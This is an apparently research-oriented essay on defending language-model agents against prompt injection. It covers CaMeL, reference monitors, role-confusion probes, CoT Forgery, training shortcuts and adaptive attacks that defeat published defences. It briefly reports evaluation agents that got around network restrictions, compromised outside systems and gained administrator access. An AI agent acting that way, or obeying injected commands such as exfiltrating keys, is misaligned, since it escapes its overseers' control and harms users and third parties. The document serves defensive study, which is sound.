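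David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using those privileges. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fully repair a language model and should limit the damage it can do when confused. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading email from strangers would then be unable to send anyone a bank statement, but it would also be unable to do much in response to the email.

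### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is designed to keep the agent useful under such restrictions. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that executes code line by line. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Maria at the address given in the notes.

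A privileged model receives the user's request, but never the notes, and writes the whole plan as a program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the language as Python. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader(notes, "What is Maria's email address?")
summary = ask_reader(notes, "Summarise this in three sentences.")
send_email(address, summary)
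```

The program fixes the sequence of tool calls before any untrusted text enters the system, and the interpreter then runs it. At each `ask_reader` line, the interpreter passes the notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to forward the user's bank statements, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it can only return text, and no line in the program opens the bank statements.

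The attacker can still corrupt the answers, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Maria's. CaMeL's third component, the interpreter, deals with this by tracking where each value came from and checking a security policy before every tool call, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. Here it would record that `address` and `summary` both derive from the notes. If the policy allows email only to addresses that the user typed or had already saved, the interpreter stops at the last line whether or not the address is genuine, and it does not need to detect an attack to do so.

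CaMeL's tags serve the same purpose as the labels that would select an adaptor, since in both designs trusted software records where the text came from. CaMeL then uses ordinary code to check that record against a written rule, whereas the adaptor scheme relies on a trained network to respond to it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal definitions to analyse what each part of such a design contributes. Separating the two models stops injected tool calls, but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. In one of its examples, an injection makes the quarantined model quote a set of notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. Tags can block that leak, but tags that follow only data are not enough for every plan, because a plan can also branch. For example, a program might ask the quarantined model whether an invoice looks genuine and, if so, pay a supplier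 and amount that the user specified. Every value in the payment is trusted, but the text of the invoice determines whether the payment happens. The interpreter could also tag everything inside the branch as untrusted, but it would then block more legitimate actions.

### Results on AgentDojo

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and performed tasks about as well as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* says that CaMeL loses comparatively little usefulness and is much more secure than three simpler defences: marking untrusted text for the model, repeating the user's request after that text, and restricting which tools the agent can use.

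Newer tests suggest that the effect of these defences on harmless tasks can vary a great deal. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence that works outside the model, on AgentDojo's tasks with several recent models. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of the harmless tasks, and two sets of attacks succeeded 50.4% and 34.7% of the time. Across nine combinations of a model with one of the two defences, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, and in some cases never, but the share of harmless tasks completed ranged from 26.3% to 66.7%. The models differ in ability, so the defences don't account for all of that spread, but a developer still could not assume that a given model would complete nearly as many harmless tasks with a defence as without one.

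CaMeL is also slow. The privileged model has to write a program and rewrite it when it produces errors, and each piece of untrusted text needs another call to the quarantined model. *ToolFence* (2026) adapted the official version of CaMeL for its comparison and found it significantly slower than defences that add a prompt or a filter.

### Rules for agents that have no fixed plan

Most agents decide on each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes surrounding them with a reference monitor, software that checks every requested action against an explicit policy. The paper also proposes giving each agent only the access its task requires and tracking where sensitive information goes. Part of the case is that researchers spent years training image classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading pictures, and attackers repeatedly fooled the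 trained classifiers. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always get past a separation of instructions and data that a model learns through training.

Its other evidence is a review of eleven attacks on real agents, all of which involved a failure to control the flow of information. In one, a code file contained a hidden instruction for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from another file and pass them to `ping`, which checks whether a server is reachable. Looking up the server's address then sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was on the list of commands that didn't need approval.

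The outer rule failed in this case, but a developer can fix it by removing `ping` from the list. After that, no wording in a code file can get the command past the approval step, provided the software enforces the list correctly. The paper calls this monotonic improvement, meaning that narrowing the set of permitted actions never readmits one the policy already excluded. Retraining a model against one attack gives no such assurance about other attacks.

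However, the guarantee depends on how well the boundary is enforced. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with some safeguards disabled used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around restrictions on their network access. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to incomplete checking, because the package service could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but it means developers must find every such route before an agent or an attacker does.

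Tracking information through a language model is harder still. If a model's input combines *n* pieces of text, a cautious monitor has to give the output *y* all of their labels:

*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ)

After an agent has read one web page and one private file, everything it writes counts as both untrusted and confidential, and a strict policy would let it do almost nothing. Separate adaptors would not remove either label, because a generated token can still draw on every earlier segment. CaMeL limits the problem by giving the quarantined model only the text relevant to each question.

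### What official bodies advise

Government agencies have mostly favoured security controls outside the model. David C wrote for the NCSC that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He advised designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain the system's actions. In August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on agents after several incidents of unsanctioned activity. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, and that it recommended isolated environments and network connections closed by default for riskier uses.

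The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is more restrictive. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Directorate has also issued guidance on the harness, the software around an agent's model. The iTnews headline *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* is a stronger claim than David C's "may never".

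A mathematical result also supports putting the boundary outside the model. In June 2026, NIST publicised a proof by Apostol Vassilev, inspired by Gödel's work on the limits of axioms. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports its conclusion that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns adversarial prompts in general, and it does not establish how hard a successful one is to find. NIST aims to make attacks harder and more expensive through continual testing and updates, and better models can still do much to help with that.

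Commercial products already combine the approaches. Claude Code now uses a model to assess proposed actions, along with permission rules and an optional sandbox, an isolated environment that the operating system enforces.

### The reply from those who work on the model

People who want to improve the model itself can agree that an outer boundary is necessary but argue that it is not enough. Their most practical objection is that many tasks require an agent to read untrusted text and then decide what to do. A user might ask an agent to install a program by following its documentation, or to do whatever the overnight email requires. A planner cannot write out the steps without seeing the text, but if it reads the text first, any instruction an attacker has put there reaches the model that controls the tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that agents often need to learn from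 a web page how to use a service, and that a ban on following any instruction in data would be too restrictive. It suggests controlled exceptions, some with human approval, but says that authorising them securely is a longstanding problem.

An outer boundary also controls only actions, so a monitor that checks tool calls cannot stop a harmful reply, such as a biased apartment recommendation. CaMeL does not protect the developer from the user, because it treats the user's request as trusted. A user could talk a car-sales assistant into ignoring its system prompt without triggering a forbidden tool call. The proposed system and user adaptors are meant to handle such conflicts between the system prompt and the user, as is training on an instruction hierarchy.

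A model that better resisted injection would help even where the outer rules work, because blocking a hijacked agent's request prevents theft but does not complete the user's task. In *AutoDojo*, attacks reduced the share of tasks that the undefended Gemini model completed from 63.2% to 40.1% in one set and 44.5% in the other. A monitor that only refused bad actions would not by itself recover the lost tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's overhead will fall as models get better at planning and writing code, though that would come from greater general ability, not resistance to injection.

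An adaptor for untrusted text would fit well in CaMeL's quarantined model. That model has to answer a trusted question about a passage without obeying any instructions in it, which is close to the task on which Penman's overlay did best. If the adaptor failed, the interpreter would still check the answer's source before any tool could use it.

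## Does a model go by the source signal or by how the text sounds?

People who want to build the source of text into the network and people who want better training disagree about how models tell one speaker from another. In ordinary conversations this hardly matters, because a user's message has a user tag and also sounds like a user. In a prompt injection, the two cues conflict. The planted sentence on the tomato page has a tool tag but reads like a request, so whether the model follows it depends on which cue has more influence. If style outweighs the tag in today's models, it might outweigh an adaptor too.

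### Role probes

Ye and colleagues measured the weight of each cue with role probes. A role probe is a simple classifier that takes a token's vector *h* from inside the network and estimates which tag the token stands under:

*P*(role *r*) = softmaxᵣ(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ)

To train the weights *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ, the team put each of 250 passages of ordinary web text under five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words stayed the same, so the probe could learn only how a tag changes the model's internal representation of the text after it.

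They then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. When the team deleted all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation under a user tag, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

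The result held for 200 other conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When users' messages were put in tool tags, they still scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. With the correct tags, they had scored 84% to nearly 100% as user text, so the wrong tags lowered the scores by only 3 to 12 points. Later layers did not correct the error.

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They conclude that tags and style shift a token's vector in the same direction, and that style has the larger effect. The probes support this, since a classifier that had learned only from tags responded strongly to style in untagged text. But the probes don't rule out that the vector also encodes the tag in another way. They measure only the directions that separate tags on neutral text, and a classifier trained on mismatched tags and styles might find the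 tag elsewhere in the same vector. The probes are also linear, so they would miss a role that the model represents nonlinearly. The team did not test models above 120 billion weights.

For system prompts, position outweighed the tags, as style did elsewhere. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored 5%.

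### Changing the style and keeping the argument

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, the team designed an attack called CoT Forgery, named after chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The attacker takes a harmful request and adds a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests, but they complied with 60% on average when forged reasoning was added. Forged justifications unrelated to safety worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't weighing the passage as someone else's argument.

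The team then had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose without changing its argument, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning cut the rate to 42%, and smoothing out the clipped syntax cut it to 26%. The probe's average reading for reasoning also fell, from 79% on the original forgeries to 29% on the rewritten ones. The model's real reasoning averaged 68%.

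A rewrite changes many things at once, so a second experiment kept the attacker's command fixed. The team hid a command to upload a secrets file in Wikipedia pages that an agent had to summarise. Around it they placed one of 212 short frames, many of which falsely declared where the command came from. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. A regression separated this score, *U*, from what the frame declared:

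log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 *U* + 0.84 (if the frame declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool)

*U* ranges from 0 to 1, and a rise of 0.2 multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3. The probe therefore predicts success even among frames with the same declared source.

Newer commercial models mostly resist CoT Forgery. According to *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), they seem to do so by detecting that a passage does not sound like their own reasoning. If so, they still judge text by its style, and they have to treat their real reasoning as suspect too.

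### Cause or correlation

A probe reading can predict obedience without measuring its cause. Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, reproduced the main effects on gpt-oss-20b and then tried to change the reading without changing the text. Shifting the model's vectors along the probe's reasoning direction for 16 harmful requests raised the readings but did not make the attacks more successful. When the reading was about 93%, rewritten forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and styled ones 75%.

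This result doesn't count against the theory, because the method was too weak to test it. When Mogford tried a direction built specifically to separate compliance from refusal, that barely changed behaviour either. A stronger method, replacing the forgery's internal vectors with those of its rewritten version, cut the forgery's success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much.

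Two of Mogford's other observations are still evidence against the probe's direction being the cause. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and rewritten forgeries lies outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe no longer predicts which forgeries succeed when they all have the same style.

Charles Ye, replying online as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are only a downstream measurement and that the rewriting experiment is hard to interpret. He based the causal claim on the agent experiment, in which the command never changed. A hidden common cause would therefore have to be affected by both real tags and false declarations, and also affect compliance. Ye argued that any such cause would have to be the perceived role or a part of it. The argument has a gap, because a frame might affect compliance in another way. A chat-style header could make the command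 stand out from the surrounding article, and a model may be more likely to act on a conspicuous command whoever seems to have written it.

A later experiment on the same model partly closed that gap. The experimenters recorded the model's vectors for commands framed as user messages and for the same commands framed as tool output, then took the average difference. Adding this difference to the tokens of commands framed as tool output raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from commands framed as user messages reduced success to almost zero. Random vectors did not have a comparable effect. Both versions had a chat-style frame, so conspicuousness cannot easily explain the result. The causal evidence is now fairly strong for this kind of agent attack, at least in one model, but the question remains open for forged reasoning.

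A model may also fail to use information that a classifier can extract from its vectors. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the best classifier predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system prompt or the user with 97% accuracy. A prediction based on the type of conflict and the phrasing was 80% accurate. But steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13% to 16%. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a steering vector built from a model's internal response to such conflicts made the model more obedient to instructions from either source.

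Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Before Actionable* that depth in the network also matters in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their prompts asked the model either to carry out a command or to summarise a note that contained it. A classifier separated the two cases with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. The team then edited the model's vectors along the corresponding direction while it chose between two tools. Edits at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, but edits at layers 18 to 22 changed it 82 to 98% of the time. The edits moved information between prompts that needed different tools, so the effect at the later layers may not come from role alone.

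### Shortcuts that training can teach

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined what models learn from role training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then inserted an order to ignore the developer's restrictions. The trained model refused the restricted request 99.8% of the time when the order was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, compared with 100% and 74% before training. Training seems to have taught the model to react to the order itself, wherever it appeared. However, a system prompt that sets a restriction and then cancels it is unusual, and refusing may be a reasonable response.

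The main experiments were cleaner because the training data contained no attacks, so the model could not learn to recognise them. The tests consisted of attacks. Each of about 2,300 training examples paired a system instruction with a user message that could be read as either data or a new instruction. In one, the system prompt asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user asks what would happen if humans could live forever, so the right reply is "Hypothetical".

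Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this data with a single LoRA in the query and key matrices. In the tests, the system prompt told the model to guard access with a password, and the user tried to extract the prompt or gain access without the password. The table shows how often the model resisted four sets of attacks taken from online games.

| Attacks | Before training | After training | Same data, with a position gap | With swapped examples added |
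|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The results after ordinary training look encouraging, but the model still followed simple injected requests to check grammar, a task similar to those in the system prompts used for training. To test whether the model relied on task type, the team swapped the contents of the system and user segments in their validation examples. The replies hardly changed. The model had learned to follow certain kinds of task, largely regardless of which segment contained them. Adding swapped examples to the training data made this shortcut useless, and resistance to attacks rose, as the last column shows.

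Wang and colleagues then found another shortcut. Real system prompts often open with general remarks, such as telling the model that it is an AI assistant. When the researchers put remarks like this before the password instruction, resistance to one type of attack dropped from 100% to below 50%. Resistance dropped much less when the remarks came after the instruction.

The remarks changed both the wording and the instruction's distance from the start, so the team tested distance alone. A transformer receives a position number for each token, and the team raised the numbers of the password instruction without altering any text. The model again gradually stopped following the instruction as these numbers rose. It had learned to give special authority to whatever came first, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that early text scores as system text even without a tag.

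The proposed remedy is a gap in the numbering. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets

*k* + 1 + *d*

instead of *k* + 1, with *d* set to 256 or 512. Numbering within each segment stays consecutive. Llama applies positions inside attention at every layer, so the gap is a source signal that acts throughout the network, though only when a token in one segment attends to a token in the other. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by just one or two points. Retraining the delimiter tokens instead brought little benefit.

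On the hardest attacks in the table, the swapped examples helped much more than the gap did. With swapped examples already in the training data, the gap worked better against the position shortcut than every alternative the team tried, including extra training on system prompts that begin with general remarks. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one by one never ends, and that a stronger signal makes the model less likely to learn new ones. Their results support the second point, but they also show that the model still needs well-chosen training data.

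### The same words under another role

In other circumstances, changing the role alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. They then put the same claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory inside a system message. Moving the claim outside the model's reasoning increased how often the model explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. At least one such move made a statistically significant difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

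Repetition, which might draw attention to the claim, explains little of the effect, because a second copy inside the model's reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. The team also tested the effect of a visible boundary separately from that of a role. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7% of the wrong claims with no second copy, 40% with a copy inside a meaningless label, and 70% with a copy in the memory block. The role doesn't account for all of the last 30 points, because even in a system message, a nonsense word worked less well than "memory".

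The effect also ran in the other direction. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust the memory without checking it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, and the final answers changed little because the models often reached the right result without mentioning the error. Each combination had only 30 tasks.

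These results are compatible with role confusion. A bare arithmetic claim has hardly any style, so the model has little besides the tag to go by. CoT Forgery, by contrast, uses passages full of a particular model's phrasing. The probes worked only because tags measurably affect how models process neutral text. Models evidently use both cues, and in the open models tested so far, a strong style usually outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

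### What an adaptor could do about style

Segment-specific adaptors have some clear advantages here, because text can't change the label that selects its adaptor by imitating another source, and because the adaptor acts on every token of a segment at every layer, including the late layers where Yu and colleagues' edits changed the choice of tool. In longer agent tasks, Yu and colleagues found that editing a single position at later layers lost much of its effect, but editing the whole injected passage or repeating the edit reduced attacks. An adaptor for tool text would in effect edit the whole passage.

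An adaptor could also do more than add its own mark, because it could remove the misleading one. Suppose that sounding like a user shows up as a component of a token's vector *x* along a direction *v* of length one. In the adaptor for tool text, training could set *B* = −*Wv* and *A* = *v*ᵀ. The layer's output would then be

*Wx* + *BAx* = *W*(*x* − (*v* · *x*) *v*)

This is what *W* would produce from the same vector with the user-like component removed. Removing it uses only one of the adaptor's 16 ranks. If the adaptors on the key and value matrices removed it at every layer, later tokens could no longer read that component from the web page, while the adaptor for the user's messages could leave it unchanged.

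Adaptors might also help against forged reasoning. Real reasoning would pass through the adaptor for generated text, while a forgery in a user's message would pass through the user adaptor. The model could then trust its own reasoning because it carries a mark that no attacker can supply, and would not have to be wary of all text in that style. The same mark could help even when there is no attacker. Ye and colleagues report that Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction, which could lead an agent to approve its own actions.

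The calculation above assumes that style lies along one known direction, but Mogford's 95% figure suggests that it is spread over many. A rank-16 correction can remove at most 16 of them from the input to each matrix. The frozen parts of each layer also still compute the style feature, and may copy it into directions that the adaptor doesn't change. Attackers can also forge cues other than style, such as a sentence declaring that the next command comes from the user. This sentence works through its meaning, and an assistant that has to summarise the page must be able to read it. An adaptor can make the model less likely to believe such a declaration only if training has taught the model to disregard it.

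One adaptor may also have to handle text from very different sources. Yu and colleagues found that edits that worked well for one kind of outside text worked poorly for others, such as workplace chat and an agent's stored memory. A single adaptor for all tool results would need to learn a correction that suits every kind of text, or developers would have to train several adaptors.

### Why training needs style and source to disagree

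The larger danger is that the model never learns to use the adaptors. Ye, writing as charlescye, suspects that models acquire their habits about roles in pretraining, which would make them difficult to override later. He expects the hard part of any such scheme to be getting the model to use the information it receives.

A toy model shows why. Let *s* be +1 if an instruction sounds like a user's and −1 if it sounds like part of a document. Let *r* be +1 if it really came from the user and −1 if it came from a tool. The model obeys when

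*z* = α*s* + β*r*

is positive, where α is the weight it gives to style and β the weight it gives to the source signal.

In ordinary conversations *s* and *r* are equal, so *z* = (α + β)*r*. The model behaves correctly whenever α + β is positive, however the sum is split between style and source. Before training, α is already positive in the frozen model, and β is zero because the adaptors add nothing. Every ordinary example therefore earns full reward from the start. GRPO provides no learning signal when rewards are equal, so β would stay near zero.

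Suppose a web page contains a sentence that sounds like a user wrote it. Here *s* = +1 and *r* = −1, so *z* = α − β, and the model ignores the sentence only if β is greater than α. If a user writes in the stiff style of a technical document, *s* = −1 and *r* = +1. The model should obey this user, which again requires β to be greater than α. Only examples like these, where style and source disagree, train the model to use the signal. Training can make β greater than α by raising β or, if the adaptors suppress style in the way just described, by lowering α.

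The training data must include both kinds of disagreement. Otherwise the model can leave β at zero and recognise attacks by their wording, as Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 seems to have done. Wording alone is not enough when a legitimate user's text reads like a document, because the model must obey that text.

The same applies to every other cue that happens to correlate with the source. Developers would have to vary the type of task, the distance from the start, the tone and any declared source independently of the real one. Swapping passages between segments deals with some of these cues, but developers can't list every cue in advance. Wang and colleagues' case for stronger signals matters most here, because if the adaptor's mark is easy to learn from, the model may learn to rely on it before finding a substitute. However, adaptors start from zero, while the frozen model can already distinguish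 styles, so style is available as a cue before the adaptor's mark is.

### An experiment that could settle it

Penman's LoRA without a marker demonstrated that benchmark scores cannot show which cue a trained model uses. In an online discussion of Ye and colleagues' work, one commenter proposed testing this more directly by removing the source signal and the style direction separately and seeing which removal changes the model's obedience.

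For segment-specific adaptors, the test would use new conversations in which style and source disagree. In one run, the experimenter would pass the web page through the user adaptor, leaving every word and tag unchanged. This would be better than switching off the tool adaptor, which would put the model in a state that never occurred in training and make unusual behaviour hard to interpret. In a separate run, the experimenter would keep the correct adaptor and remove the style directions from the page's vectors. These directions would be estimated beforehand from pairs of passages with the same content and source but different styles.

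| Change | If the model relies on the adaptor | If the model relies on style |
|---|---|---|
| Web page passes through the user adaptor | It obeys planted commands more often | Little changes |
| Style directions removed from a user-sounding command on the page | Little changes | It obeys the command less often |

If neither change has an effect, the model is probably recognising attacks by some other feature, or the edits are too weak. Mogford's experience shows that to tell these apart, the experimenter needs a direction already known to change obedience, to prove that the method is strong enough, and random directions of the same size, to prove that the effect is specific. Yu and colleagues' results show that the edits should also cover the whole passage and a range of layers, since edits to the wrong layers can do nothing even where a classifier reads the role easily.

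Zverev and colleagues ran something like the first half of this test in ASIDE by giving hidden requests the vectors used for instruction tokens. The source signal affected whether the model followed the requests, but they did not measure how much the style of the text still mattered.

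## Do the defences hold when attackers adapt?

Many of the best results for source signals and for training come from fixed lists of attacks written before the defences existed. A defence can score well by handling those attacks and close variants, but a real attacker can read about the defence and write something else. The open model gpt-oss-20b followed none of the planted instructions on the fixed list of InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues then trained a second model to write injections for the same benchmark, and these succeeded 97% of the time. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that tests should use the strongest attacks available because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

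### Small failure rates and many attempts

Even an accurate success rate can look more reassuring than it is, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5%, the attacker has an even chance after 139 attempts and a 99.3% chance after 1,000.

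An attack success rate of 0.5% is realistic for a good model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models would read. An attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. There were 8,648 successes, which accumulated at a roughly constant pace throughout the contest. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

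The formula is too pessimistic, however, because some scenarios are much harder than others, so real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate of very strong attacks on that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. If half of the scenarios were impossible for the attacker and attempts on the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. But the attacker would get through in 31% of scenarios after ten attempts and 50% after a hundred, which is much closer to the reported rates.

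An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on live websites. Replayed word for word, the injections succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks. When a program revised them after each failure, using the target agent's behaviour as feedback, the average success rate across agents was 78.8%, and the highest was 95.4%.

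Attack success is also correlated across users. Everyone who uses a product relies on the same model, so a text that hijacks one person's assistant may well hijack thousands.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude when every attack has failed. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident that *p*, the chance of an attempt succeeding, was below 0.05%. But this bound applies only to attempts like the ones people made, and Willison pointed out that 6,000 failures don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

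### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of defences against adaptive attacks. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence. The automated methods were a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an injection, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and an optimisation that uses the target model's weights. The team also held a contest for human attackers.

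| Kind of defence | Defence | Highest automated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Extra prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
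| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, while the others are meant to stop prompt injection. The benchmarks also differed, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

Spotlighting sets text apart with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both emphasise the user's task, which doesn't help when the planted text is presented as a necessary step in that task. StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers were trained on attacks prepared in advance, and the new attacks weren't among them. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against these trained defences mostly by imitating a system prompt, as role confusion would predict.

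The filters missed injections that read like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine notes, and some filters were already too strict to be practical. With Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check for signs that injected text has taken control of the model, but the attackers found texts that took control and still passed the check. Against MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate even without knowledge of the defence.

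The result for Meta-SecAlign matters most to the case for training. Its inventors had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo. The search raised this to 96%, compared with 100% for the Llama model it is based on. The defence did slow the search, which typically needed 37 queries to find a working injection, compared with 14 for the plain Llama model. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted attack better than either. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, after a median of 58 queries.

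More than 500 people took part in the contest, for prizes worth $20,000. On the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%.

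Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, in which the planner never sees the injected text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a point in favour of a boundary outside the model, although they add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

### Retesting StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy

An earlier retest had cast doubt on training as a defence. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, noticed that the evidence for StruQ and SecAlign came mainly from one planted instruction, which told the model to print a particular phrase. A model can learn to resist that instruction without learning to resist others. The team instead planted instructions for various tasks, such as detecting spam, correcting grammar and answering multiple-choice questions,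 and scored how well the model performed the attacker's task from 0 to 1.

With a standard hand-written template, the attacker's tasks scored between 0.03 and 0.14 on the defended Llama-3-8B models, so both defences worked fairly well. Attack strings optimised with the model's weights scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on the two benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Strings also adapted to the defences scored 1.00 on both benchmarks against StruQ, and 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. The optimised attacks covered only 50 examples on one benchmark and 25 on the other, but the differences are too large to be noise.

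The adapted attack exploited the delimiters. Both defences remove their reserved tokens from untrusted text, but some ordinary tokens have similar embeddings and can partly substitute for them. Segment-specific adaptors do not have this weakness, because their labels do not depend on the text. However, the model could still respond to a label incorrectly, in the ways that the other results show.

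Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, in which OpenAI had deployed its instruction hierarchy. The hand-written template alone scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it. This result shows how poorly a defence can generalise beyond the attacks its developers had in mind, although the deployment was an early one and OpenAI's later training data produced far better results.

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign, also with full access to the weights. Their attacks reached success rates of up to 70%.

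Both defences also reduce performance on legitimate tasks more than the original studies reported. On the two benchmarks, the undefended Llama model scored 0.65 and 0.45 on these tasks, while the StruQ version scored 0.54 and 0.35 and the SecAlign version 0.48 and 0.34. The original studies compared each defended model's replies with those of a third, older model. This method can hide such a loss, because the defended and undefended models will both score well if the older model is weak enough.

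### A source signal against a trained attacker

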